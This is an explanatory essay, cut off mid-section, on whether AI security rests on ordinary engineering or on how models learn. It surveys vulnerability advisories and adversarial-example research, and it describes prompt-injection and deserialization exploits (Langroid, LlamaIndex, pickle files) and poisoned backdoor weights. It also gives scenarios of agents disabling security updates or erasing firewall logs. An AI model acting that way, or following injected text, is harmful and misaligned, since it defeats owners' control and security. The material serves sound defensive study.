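# Whether the Security of AI Systems Depends on Engineering Practice or on the Designers' Competence

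## The question and the parts of an AI system

An AI system is a trained model together with the ordinary programs, machines and network connections that let people use it. ChatGPT is one, and so is the system in a car that recognises road signs. An AI system is secure if it does what its owner permits and nothing else, even when someone tries to make it do otherwise. People disagree about how much of this security comes from the practices that protect any other computer and how much depends on the way models learn.

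According to a common view, an AI system is safe if its programmers are good and its owner keeps the software up to date, limits its network access and replaces old machines. On this view, a program does what its instructions specify, so if it does something unintended, some instruction or setting is wrong. A skilled person can find the fault, and once it is corrected, it stays corrected. Attackers need faults to get in, so good programmers make a system safer by leaving fewer of them, and regular updates make it safer by removing the ones people have found. Network limits keep attackers away from the faults that remain, and newer machines still receive fixes from their manufacturers. Because an AI system is a set of programs running on computers, all of this should apply to it.

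Some failures at AI companies fit this view well. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs. In one, engineers deployed a wrong setting to some servers, and Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into its answers to English questions. The engineers found the change and reversed it. No attacker was involved, but as the everyday view predicts, a person made a mistake and other people found and undid it.

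The view holds that bad programming causes failures and that good upkeep prevents them, but one claim can be true without the other. A model may have a harmful behaviour that no programmer wrote, and a simple permission setting elsewhere in the system may still stop that behaviour from doing damage. A team can also write flawless code around a model that fails anyway. The two questions to answer are therefore what causes AI systems to fail and which defences work against each cause.

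### The four parts

The *weights* are the numbers that a model has learned, often billions of them, stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. They determine the probability of each possible answer to a given input. People choose the training procedure and the data, but the procedure sets the individual numbers.

The *surrounding software* is the ordinary code that loads the model, passes users' requests to it, picks words from its output and connects it to other programs. Programmers write it line by line. It usually includes a system prompt, which is standing instructions in plain language that the software places ahead of each request.

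To users, changes in this code can look exactly like changes in the model. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become less capable. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, introduced a caching bug and added restrictions to the prompt. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's explanation of the bug. The software should have cleared the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Anthropic reported no fault in its API, the direct connection through which other companies' programs reach its models, and this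 is good evidence that the weights were fine.

*Hardware* carries out the arithmetic. Manufacturers determine how a chip behaves, and ideally the choice of chip makes no difference to the answers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on each. In practice, the chip can affect the answers. For Google's chips, the compiler (the program that translates code into a chip's own instructions) compiled some steps to run at 32-bit precision and others at 16-bit. The steps then gave different results for which word was most probable, and sometimes the most probable word was dropped from consideration.

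*Network connections*, which administrators set, determine which other computers the system can reach and which can reach it. They do not change the weights, but they determine whose text reaches the model and how far the effects of its output can spread. For instance, a model with a web search tool takes in text written by strangers, and it may follow some of that text as an instruction (prompt injection).

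### How training sets behaviour

A language model learns by predicting text. In outline:

1. Developers choose a structure for the model: a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which start out random.
2. A training program feeds in a piece of text with the next word missing, say "The capital of France is", and the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)
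3. The program compares this with the word that really came next. If the model gave "Paris" the probability *p*, the error is −ln *p*. At *p* = 0.02 the error is about 3.9; at *p* = 1 it is zero.
4. For each weight, the program calculates how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error: new weight = old weight − *η* × slope, where *η* is a small number that the developers pick.
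5. The program repeats this across the whole dataset.

The dataset is too large for anyone to know what is in it. Boyd Kane's essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025) gives the example of FineWeb, a popular collection of about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 85,000 years to finish it.

Developers then usually train the model further on its own answers. They score the answers and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is called the *reward*, and the method is called reinforcement learning.

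When someone asks the model a question, the weights stay fixed. The software computes the probabilities for the next word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Before each draw, Anthropic keeps only the most likely words, whose probabilities together reach a threshold of typically 0.99 or 0.999. The same code runs whether the question is about France or income tax, and it contains no facts about either. A programmer tracing a wrong answer through the code would therefore find multiplications that work correctly.

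OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case in unusual detail. After the company released its model GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, although nobody had asked for this. Staff eventually noticed that 66.7% of the mentions came from answers in an optional "Nerdy" style, which accounted for only 2.5% of all answers. OpenAI had trained that style with a reward for playful language. Staff audited the training data and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

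The reward applied only to the Nerdy style, yet the creatures also became more common outside it, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made the words more frequent, some of the model's answers were reused as examples in later training, and that training strengthened the pattern. People made every choice along the way, and the developers' choice of what to reward was flawed, but they could discover its effect only by studying the model's behaviour.

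### Security terms

Suppose a company downloads models from the internet and opens them with a loading program. If that program runs any commands it finds inside a model file, it has a *vulnerability*, a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring ask developers to guard against this specific weakness. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability, such as a model file with a hidden command that sends the company's passwords to an attacker. If the attacker uses that file before the loading program's maintainers know about the flaw, the flaw is a *zero-day*, and no fix exists yet. A *patch* is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Here it would be a new version of the loading program that ignores such commands, and it would protect only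 the machines on which someone installs it.

A *misconfiguration* is a wrong setting in software that otherwise works as written. In 2026 guidance written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The guidance is about *agents*, which are models connected to tools so that their output causes actions. A model that reads customers' complaints and issues refunds is an agent.

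### Three candidate causes

An AI system may fail because of a mistake in code or configuration, where somebody meant to do something correctly and got it wrong. Anthropic's stray Thai characters are an example.

It may be *a known practice left undone*. The joint guidance describes an imaginary organisation that, to save trouble, gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of the agent's access and approves payments. Every program may work as designed, but the organisation failed to limit each user and program to the access it needs, a precaution that security specialists have recommended for decades.

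Or it may be *a property of learned systems* that follows from how training determines behaviour. The goblins belong here, as do adversarial examples, such as a stop sign with a few stickers that a model reads as a speed limit. The guidance gives an example that is particularly awkward for the everyday view, in which an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts.

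One incident can have more than one cause. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an agent installs patches on a company's devices and has permission to change almost any file. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply the latest patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing the record of what passed through the firewall. This happened both because the model had not learned to treat an improper request differently from any other and because the people who set up the agent gave it permission to delete logs.

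Here, *competence* means the ability to avoid mistakes and omissions, and to design around the properties of learned systems. Designing around a property means accepting that the model will sometimes fail and arranging the rest of the system so that a failure has little effect. The Berkman Klein Center's *Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) summarises a proposal of this kind by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and co-authors. Their defence assumes that an attacker will get a hostile instruction into the model and focuses on restricting what can happen next.

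The definition leaves out the ability to remove the property itself. If nobody knows how to train a model without a certain weakness, a team is no less competent than its rivals because its model has that weakness, though it may well be less competent if it connects the model to the payroll system.

### Who argues what

The writers who disagree about this are often answering different questions. Schneier and officials at CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, ask mainly how attackers will get in. Kane and David Manheim, who wrote *AI Is Not Software*, ask how models go wrong and whether anyone can repair them.

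Lai and Spring, setting out the CISA position, argue that AI is "a type of software system" and that manufacturers must make it secure by design. This means treating customers' security as a core requirement from the first plans to the product's retirement, and selling products that are safe without extra configuration or cost. In their view, AI developers have neglected standard practice. They want developers to use memory-safe programming languages and to record flaws in AI products in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. They accept that problems specific to AI, including adversarial examples, will remain after developers adopt standard practice, but those problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft a deceptive input or break into the computer and change the output there, and attackers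 already know how to break in.

The joint guidance, which CISA co-wrote, keeps the premise that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" but says more about the model. It warns of abilities that designers "did not explicitly program or anticipate" and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance, it listed "emergent behaviors" among the new risks but still recommended that organisations manage those risks within their existing security frameworks.

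Kane thinks the public has learned a true lesson about software and is wrongly applying it to AI models. After forty years of warnings, people know that bugs can do serious harm and that someone can fix them. He argues that the second point does not hold for models. A careful reader can find a bug in particular lines of code, but a model's bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of a large share of its training data, and nobody can trace it to particular items. A programmer who fixes a bug can expect it to stay fixed, whereas developers who retrain a model learn only that the behaviour has stopped for the prompts they tried. They also cannot start from a specification such as "never tells the user to commit a crime" and train a model that is certain to meet it.

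The contrast is less sharp for large, complex systems, where Kane acknowledges that his claims about ordinary software break down. One example is a further compiler bug that Anthropic encountered with Google's chips. The bug appeared or vanished depending on which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Still, the engineers eventually traced the bug to a single operation and replaced that operation.

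Manheim (2024), in *AI Is Not Software*, goes further than Kane and rejects classifying AI as software. He notes that people take and edit wedding photographs with software, but nobody responds to a bad photograph by looking for the bug. Similarly, he argues, a model runs on software but is not a set of instructions that a human wrote. Readers objected that running a model is literally executing code, and that ordinary programs also contain data, behave randomly and fail in ways their programmers never foresaw.

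In a follow-up a few weeks later, Manheim conceded that he had misstated the case. He adopted a reader's comparison that an AI system is software in roughly the way that a human being is chemistry. This is true, and a doctor needs some chemistry, but chemistry is seldom a useful way to explain what a person does. With help from the researcher Abram Demski, he also drew on the history of computing. Every program is physically a state of some circuit, yet programmers needed concepts that circuit designers did not have. Manheim expects deep learning to need new concepts too. He adds that any large program has people who understand at least large sections of it, whereas a large model may have no one who does.

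In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, first published in 2020, Schneier accepts that models bring new risks but predicts that most attackers won't exploit them. Researchers had shown that stickers could make a model misread a stop sign, but Schneier argues that an attacker who breaks into the system can simply swap the labels for "stop" and "45 mi/h". He compares this to cryptography, where mathematicians have spent decades breaking ciphers, but attackers mostly target the computers, programs and people on either side of the cipher because they are so much weaker. He expects the same with models, since it is easier to steal one by hacking the machine that stores it than to reconstruct it from thousands of careful questions.

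He sees limits to the parallel. Machine learning has nothing like the mathematical soundness of cryptography. Attacking a model through its normal inputs is also safer for the attacker than breaking into a network, because it uses the system as intended. Such an attack may also be easier to repeat against many targets.

When he forecast that the surrounding software would become the weakest link, he assumed that models would become more secure as the science matured. In January 2026, Schneier and Raghavan wrote in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that general safeguards against prompt injection are impossible with today's language models. The causes they give nearly match those above. They attribute models' overconfidence and eagerness to please to choices developers make in training, and the lack of any reflex to stop and check an odd request to deficient engineering.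 They think resistance to prompt injection itself will take fundamental advances in the science, and they do not know whether it is possible at all for a model that receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel.

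## Programming errors in the software around the model

Public records of flaws in AI products consist mostly of mistakes that programmers already knew from other software. This is consistent with Schneier's prediction that most attackers would target the ordinary software around the model, but it is partly because people created those records to track such mistakes.

### A model file that runs commands

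A typical flaw is that a program runs commands hidden in a model file, as the loading program described earlier does. Such a file should hold only the weights and a description of how they fit together. Programmers write much AI software in Python, whose built-in file format, pickle, can store almost anything a program has in memory. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding the stored object, and these steps can include calling a function. When a program opens the file, it carries out the steps in order.

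The program is designed for steps such as "make a table of this size and fill it with these numbers". A hostile file contains those too, so the model works normally afterwards, but it also contains a step that calls a function for running operating-system commands. The loading program does not check whether a step relates to the weights. The command runs with all the permissions of the person who opened the file, who may well be an engineer with access to the company's servers.

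*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from Transformers, a popular code library for running language models. An attacker could prepare a model file that ran commands as soon as someone loaded it, before the model had computed anything. The underlying mistake, called unsafe deserialization, is rebuilding objects from untrusted data without checking it. Researchers had studied it extensively before language models existed.

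Programmers usually fix this by restricting the loading program to a short list of approved functions or by switching to a file format that holds only numbers and labels, so that there is no code to run. According to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, converting to a safe format removes the risk. Conversion does not change the weights or the model's answers, so it does nothing about harmful weights. For example, a model trained to misbehave whenever it sees a secret phrase will still do so after conversion.

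### What the advisories contain

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) used security advisories to study which kinds of flaw are common. They searched the advisories on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, for terms such as "gpt", "llama" and "langchain", and found 295 from January 2025 to January 2026. Most give the type of weakness, taken from a public list called the Common Weakness Enumeration.

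Code injection, in which a program lets an outsider's text become part of its own code, was the most common type, with 24 occurrences. Command injection, where the text becomes part of an operating-system command, and unsafe deserialization each occurred 22 times. Web pages that run an attacker's script and file requests that reach outside their permitted folder were less common. The researchers found no new class of coding weakness specific to language models. About four-fifths of the flaws already had a fix when the researchers collected the data.

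The absence of a new class is weaker evidence than it seems, because Shifat and colleagues counted labels that other people had chosen from an existing list. A new kind of weakness would have shown up only if the list already had a name for it. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, reports that a working group is drafting AI-related additions to the list. Still, "code injection" accurately describes what went wrong in the code, and programmers know how to prevent it.

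To study how the flaws might do harm, the researchers then excluded software only loosely connected to language models and drew 100 of the remaining advisories at random. Two people independently labeled each advisory using a list of ten risks in language-model applications compiled by OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance. An advisory could have several labels, and 37 did.

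The most common label was *supply chain*, which applied to 44 advisories and means that the risk comes from a component someone else supplied. *Excessive agency*, which means that the software lets a model do more than it should, applied to 20, and *prompt injection* applied to 18.

The supply-chain figure is hard to interpret. GitHub's advisories cover packages that developers build into their own products, so nearly any flaw in one is a supply-chain risk for somebody. Many of the 44 came from quite basic faults. Nine let an attacker run operating-system commands, and six let users reach a sensitive function without logging in.

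The overlaps that Shifat and colleagues report imply that 13 of the 18 prompt-injection advisories were also labeled as excessive agency, careless handling of the model's output, or both. In one of these, an attacker's text changes the instructions that a model sends to a tool, which passes them unchecked to a part of the system that runs commands. GitHub's standard form has no field for the model's role, so someone who counts only the weakness types would see command injection and might reasonably assume that no model was involved.

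### Attacks that need the model

Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two cases by asking whether an attack needs a language model to work. They started with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays people to report flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888 recorded flaws from three public databases. Five researchers then traced how an attacker's input could reach the point where it did damage.

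They judged 2,772 of the flaws unrelated to language models and kept 116. In 75 of those, the attack bypasses the model, as with a malicious model file. The other 41, or 1.4% of the original flaws, require the model. They found a similar pattern in an earlier dataset that some of them had helped compile, where 11 of 1,229 flaws required a model.

These percentages depend heavily on which flaws are counted. The components on Huntr include general computing frameworks, and flaws in those lower the share. The researchers also left doubtful cases out of the 41. Among the 116 flaws they kept, the share is 35%. The model is therefore essential to between about 1% and a third of recorded attacks, depending on how much of the surrounding software one counts as part of an AI system.

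In 20 of the 41 cases, the software runs code or a formula that the model has written. For example, in Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, an attacker could induce the agent to put a malicious expression into its plan for searching a table. The program evaluated any expression in the plan, which could give the attacker control of the computer. In seven cases, the software runs a database query written by the model, and in another seven, the model picks a tool or decides what to send to it. In the last seven, the software displays or interprets the model's output unsafely.

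A flaw like Langroid's has two causes. The model followed an attacker's text, as learned systems are prone to do, and a programmer wrote code that runs whatever the model produces. The attacker's text reached the program through the model, and the code handled it as trusted input. A model that never followed hostile text would have prevented the attack, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a model won't. The programmer could also have prevented it by following a rule programmers have known for decades, which is not to run text from strangers.

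Flaws that need the model also tend to be more severe. Of the 41 such flaws, 51.2% are rated "critical", the highest severity level. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gap. In the abstract, the critical share is 15.5% higher than for flaws that bypass the model and 30.3% higher than for conventional flaws, while in the main text the differences are 28.8% and 35.1%. Flaws that need the model have the higher share in both versions, but I would not rely much on either pair of numbers.

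Part of the gap may come from the type of flaw. About half of the 41 flaws let an attacker run code, and such flaws get a high rating in any software.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI tools can repair these flaws. They paired five repair tools with four language models and gave each of the 20 pairings a description of every flaw it could handle. A repair counted only if it blocked every version of the attack they tried and left the normal features working. On average, the pairings repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need the model. According to the main text, this is 10.8 percentage points below the rate for flaws that bypass the model and 15.5 below the rate for conventional flaws. The introduction gives 10.8 as the gap to conventional flaws, but the detailed results support the main text. The conventional rate comes partly from published leaderboards for other tests, so flaws that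 bypass the model are the better comparison.

Even that gap is uncertain. The most successful pairing repaired 54% of the flaws that need the model and 56% of those that do not. When the study adjusted for programming language, severity, year or repair tool one at a time, the odds of a successful repair were still 40% to 44% lower for flaws that need the model. When it adjusted for everything together, the odds were only 22% lower, and the researchers give no margin of error for that figure.

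A failed repair to LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting language models to data, shows why these flaws are awkward to fix. LlamaIndex ran database queries that a model had written, so an attacker could get the model to write a query containing the command ATTACH DATABASE, which can create files on the computer. A repair tool blocked queries that contained dangerous words, but it also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead configured the database to refuse the action itself, however the query is worded, so the hostile query now fails even if the model writes it.

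Developers had produced patches for all 116 flaws in the dataset. This is an encouraging sign that flaws in code can be fixed, but it also means the dataset contains no problem that developers could not fix.

### What the catalogue leaves out

The CVE catalogue gained 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

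Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, counted 6,086 AI-related entries from 2018 to 2025. They work for Trend Micro, a security vendor that benefits when customers worry about such numbers. About half of the entries concern graphics chips and other AI hardware, mainly memory errors in drivers and similar low-level software. A graphics driver has the same flaw whether the chip runs a model or a video game.

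The number of entries also depends on how hard people look for flaws, so it is not a direct measure of how dangerous the software is. AI-related entries rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, and Girnus and colleagues attribute the jump to Google's audit of TensorFlow, its software for building models. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), the security analyst Jerry Gamblin said that the whole catalogue has grown partly because more organisations now report flaws. Participants said that AI tools were adding to the volume of reports, including false ones.

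Some kinds of failure hardly appear in the CVE catalogue. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (to read secrets, alter data or stop the system from working). The rules normally count insecure default settings, but not risky settings that an authorised user chose, provided that people commonly understand what those settings do. They also normally exclude products that were never publicly available. If a company gave its purchasing agent access to every account, as in the joint guidance's example, the mistake would probably get no entry, however much money the company lost. The catalogue therefore can't show how often organisations neglect precautions such as limiting an agent's access.

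It also contains little about how models behave. The rules forbid refusing an entry solely because a flaw involves AI, but NVIDIA argues that a model's weights are usually the wrong thing to list. An entry should help people find and fix a particular flaw. Any model can misread an altered image or reveal some of its training data if attackers have unrestricted access to it, so an entry for one model would describe something true of all models. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query. The fault is in the application that let the query through, so the entry should be for the application.

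NVIDIA allows one exception. If an attacker has poisoned the training data to plant a hidden behaviour, an entry may be useful because people can identify the resulting weights and avoid them.

NVIDIA supplies AI products, so it has an interest in keeping models out of a public catalogue of flaws. But it also supplies much of the surrounding software, which it wants the entries to cover instead. It accounted for 15 of the 35 AI-related flaws that researchers submitted to Trend Micro's bug bounty programme, more than any other company. Its position is also close to that of the specialists who advise the catalogue. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record that a working group on AI thought most problems arose in applications of models, not in the models themselves. Zafran reports that, under an early proposal from that group, a prompt injection that merely gets past a filter would generally receive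 no entry, but one that exposes personal data could.

NVIDIA's argument is convincing as a rule for keeping a useful list, but much less so as an account of causes. When an altered stop sign fools a model, NVIDIA blames the application for not detecting or limiting the hostile input. This would be a programmer's mistake if programmers had a reliable way to detect such inputs. If they have none, listing the failure under the application does not make the application its cause.

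AI companies draw a similar line when they decide which problems outsiders may report as security flaws. A study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies found that only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Prompt injection was eligible in 10 of the 14 policies that addressed it, while jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, were eligible in 3 of 11. These samples are small, and a vendor that does not mention a problem may still accept reports of it. Among the reasons vendors give, Google notes that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. OpenAI says that problems with a model's security are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

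The same researchers looked at about 320 publicly reported AI incidents involving these vendors. Just over half concerned discriminatory or toxic output, or failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves, and another 15% concerned misinformation. This record has its own bias, because it relies on news reports and public submissions, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a flaw that a company quietly fixed. Many of the incidents are also not security failures in the narrow sense. Still, taken alone, this list would suggest that AI's problems come mainly from models, whereas the CVE catalogue would suggest that they come almost entirely from code.

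Neither list can therefore show what share of AI failures programmers cause. Measuring that share would require sampling failures without regard to their cause and tracing each one through the code, the settings and the model. The advisories do support the narrower claim that AI products contain many ordinary flaws, that attackers can use most of them without involving the model, and that competent programmers know how to fix them.

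## Failures that arise from learning

An AI system can also fail when its code and settings are correct. The software applies the weights as its programmers intended, but training has produced weights that give a wrong answer. This happens when somebody slightly alters an input to make a model misread it, or when a model learns to score well on its training measure without doing what its developers wanted.

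### How small changes add up

A very simple model can show how an adversarial example works. Suppose the model decides whether a picture shows a cat. It takes 10,000 inputs, each the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. It multiplies each input by a weight, which is either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If this total, the score, is above zero, the model answers "cat". One picture of a cat has a score of 1.5.

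An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, which is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 changes together lower it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0, from 1.5 to −0.5. The model no longer labels the picture "cat", although a person would hardly notice the change to the picture.

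If the attacker instead brightens or darkens each pixel at random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel, and the net change is typically √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. To cancel a score of 1.5, the net change would have to be 75 times its typical size. A model can therefore classify grainy photographs correctly and still misclassify a picture that looks clean.

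The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). In general, if a model has *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, an attacker who can change each input by *ε* can move the score by *ε* × *m* × *n*. With more inputs, the attacker can move the score further without changing any pixel by more.

The attacker's faint pattern can outweigh a whole cat because it lines up perfectly with the weights. If half of the weights are positive, scores in this model can range from −50 to 50, so a picture that scores 1.5 hardly lines up with the weights at all.

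### Whether deep networks behave this way

Modern models are deep networks, which pass the input through many layers with nonlinear steps in between. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are still close to linear, because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. An attacker could then treat the network as a weighted sum for inputs close to a given picture.

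To test this, they calculated how the model's error would change if each input rose slightly, then moved every input by the same small amount in whichever direction increased the error. Training uses much the same calculation, but holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

The attack worked on several kinds of network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one deep network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes were up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read the digits, which are almost pure black and white. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changes of 0.007 per pixel, too small to see, were enough to fool a network.

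"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports a test of random noise as a defence. Networks trained on randomly altered digits still misread 86% to 90% of the adversarial ones, while a network trained on adversarial digits misread 17.9%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption more directly. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were strictly true, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the networks were *less* linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. According to the paper, this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

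It does refute the strict version, and it means that nobody can predict a deep network's new score with the simple multiplication used in the cat example. But the attack only needs the slopes at the original picture to be a good enough guide for a short distance, and the high error rates suggest that they often are. Many tiny changes can therefore still add up in a deep network.

### What the training data contributes

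Near-linearity explains how an attacker can move the score, but not why the weights respond to patterns that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the weights respond to them because many of these patterns help to tell cats from dogs.

A *feature*, in their terms, is any number calculated from a picture, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if *y* × *f* is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every picture. A cat's ears would be a robust feature, whereas a faint texture might be useful but easy to reverse. Training for accuracy does not distinguish between them, so the model uses both.

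They tested this with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and pick a class at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary model classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered picture "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new model on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary, unaltered ones.

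The second model classified 63.3% of the ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a model trained on the original data. It had evidently learned something true about cats from pictures in which people see dogs. If the alterations were just noise that happened to cause errors in the first model, the second should have learned nothing useful from them.

Some of the visible content might still have matched the new labels, and Gabriel Goh found that a model can get a small amount of accuracy this way. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the experiment, in which each class had a fixed substitute, so that all dogs were labelled "cat". A model relying on what people see would then call every ordinary dog a cat, but the new model got 43.7% right. On a subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the original version and 64.4% in the stricter one. This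 is strong evidence that ordinary training data contains useful patterns that people do not notice.

The theory also explains why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Models that learn from similar data pick up similar patterns. When the researchers trained five network designs on relabelled pictures, the designs that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

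Some adversarial examples have a different origin. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed some that contain no useful pattern, so no model can learn from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), which repeats the relabelling experiment, calls these "adversarial bugs". Despite the name, they are weaknesses in one particular set of weights, not mistakes in the code.

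Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that models may see too few examples. They analysed an artificial problem with two classes and *d* inputs, where each input carries a signal of about 1 and noise of the order of *d*^¼. With 10,000 inputs, the noise is about ten times as strong as the signal.

One labelled example is enough to classify new cases with at most 1% error. The program uses the example as its weights, and over thousands of inputs the noise cancels while the signal adds up. But each weight is mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit all of them at once, as with the cat. Averaging over many examples removes the noise from the weights. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for any learning algorithm, the number of examples a robust model needs grows roughly in proportion to *ε*²√*d*.

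Robustness requires many more examples for some kinds of data but not for others. In a second artificial problem, every input is either black or white. A simple weighted sum again needs many more examples to be robust, but a model that first rounds each input to black or white does not, because the rounding erases small changes. This may be why researchers had already reached about 90% accuracy under attack on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. On CIFAR-10, a network resisted attacks on practically all of its training pictures but only 47% of new ones, while its accuracy on new, unaltered pictures was 87%. One would expect such a gap between training and new pictures under attack if the network had too little data.

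Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried supplying much more. They trained a model on 300 million computer-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10 and reached 74% accuracy under attack, three percentage points above the previous record. They also trained many smaller models and fitted a formula for the error:

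error = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but *E* remains. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited data. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas training the paper's best model took a little over 10²¹. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but even if it were off by a large factor, the computation required would still be far beyond what is feasible.

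Some of the remaining 10% comes from a fault in the test. When the researchers showed the attacked pictures to a small group of people, they also got only about 90% right, because in roughly a tenth of cases the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. If a picture no longer looks like a horse, a model that stops labelling it as one is arguably correct. However, the comparison favours people, because the attacks targeted the model's weaknesses and nobody can calculate the equivalent slopes for a human brain.

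### Whether geometry makes some vulnerability unavoidable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples. In the simplest version of their argument, every possible picture is a point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in *n*-dimensional space. If *n* is large, almost the whole surface lies very close to any boundary that divides it in half. A class that covers at most half of the surface must therefore have nearly all of its area close to its border, whatever the border's shape, so a small change can move almost any picture in the class across it.

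They prove that a random picture from such a class is either already misclassified or within distance *ε* of a picture with a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − *V* × √(π/8) × e^(−(*n*−1)*ε*²/2)

*V* measures how concentrated the class is. It equals 1 if the pictures are spread evenly over the sphere, and a million if their densest point is a million times denser than an even spread.

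With *n* = 10,000, *ε* = 0.05 and *V* = 1, only about two pictures in a million can be safe. With *V* = 1,000,000, the formula gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Real pictures are highly concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and nobody knows the value of *V* for photographs of cats.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every possible input. It doesn't apply to a classifier that may answer "I don't know", although an attacker could then make the classifier give that answer to everything. Real pictures, with brightness values between 0 and 1, lie in a cube rather than on the surface of a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for the cube, but it usually guarantees little when the limit on changes applies to each pixel separately, as it does in the cat example and in the most common tests.

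Their experiments also complicate the idea that more inputs make a model easier to fool. The researchers enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. The best possible classifier would be just as hard to fool on the enlarged digits, relative to their size, but ordinary training produced classifiers that were much easier to fool. They then compared the enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have about as many inputs. Models for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, even when trained to resist attacks. The researchers suspect that the variety of the pictures matters more than the number of pixels.

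"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" concludes that its title question is "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but that limit depends on the data, how much the attacker may change an input and how one measures the change.

### How robust the best models are

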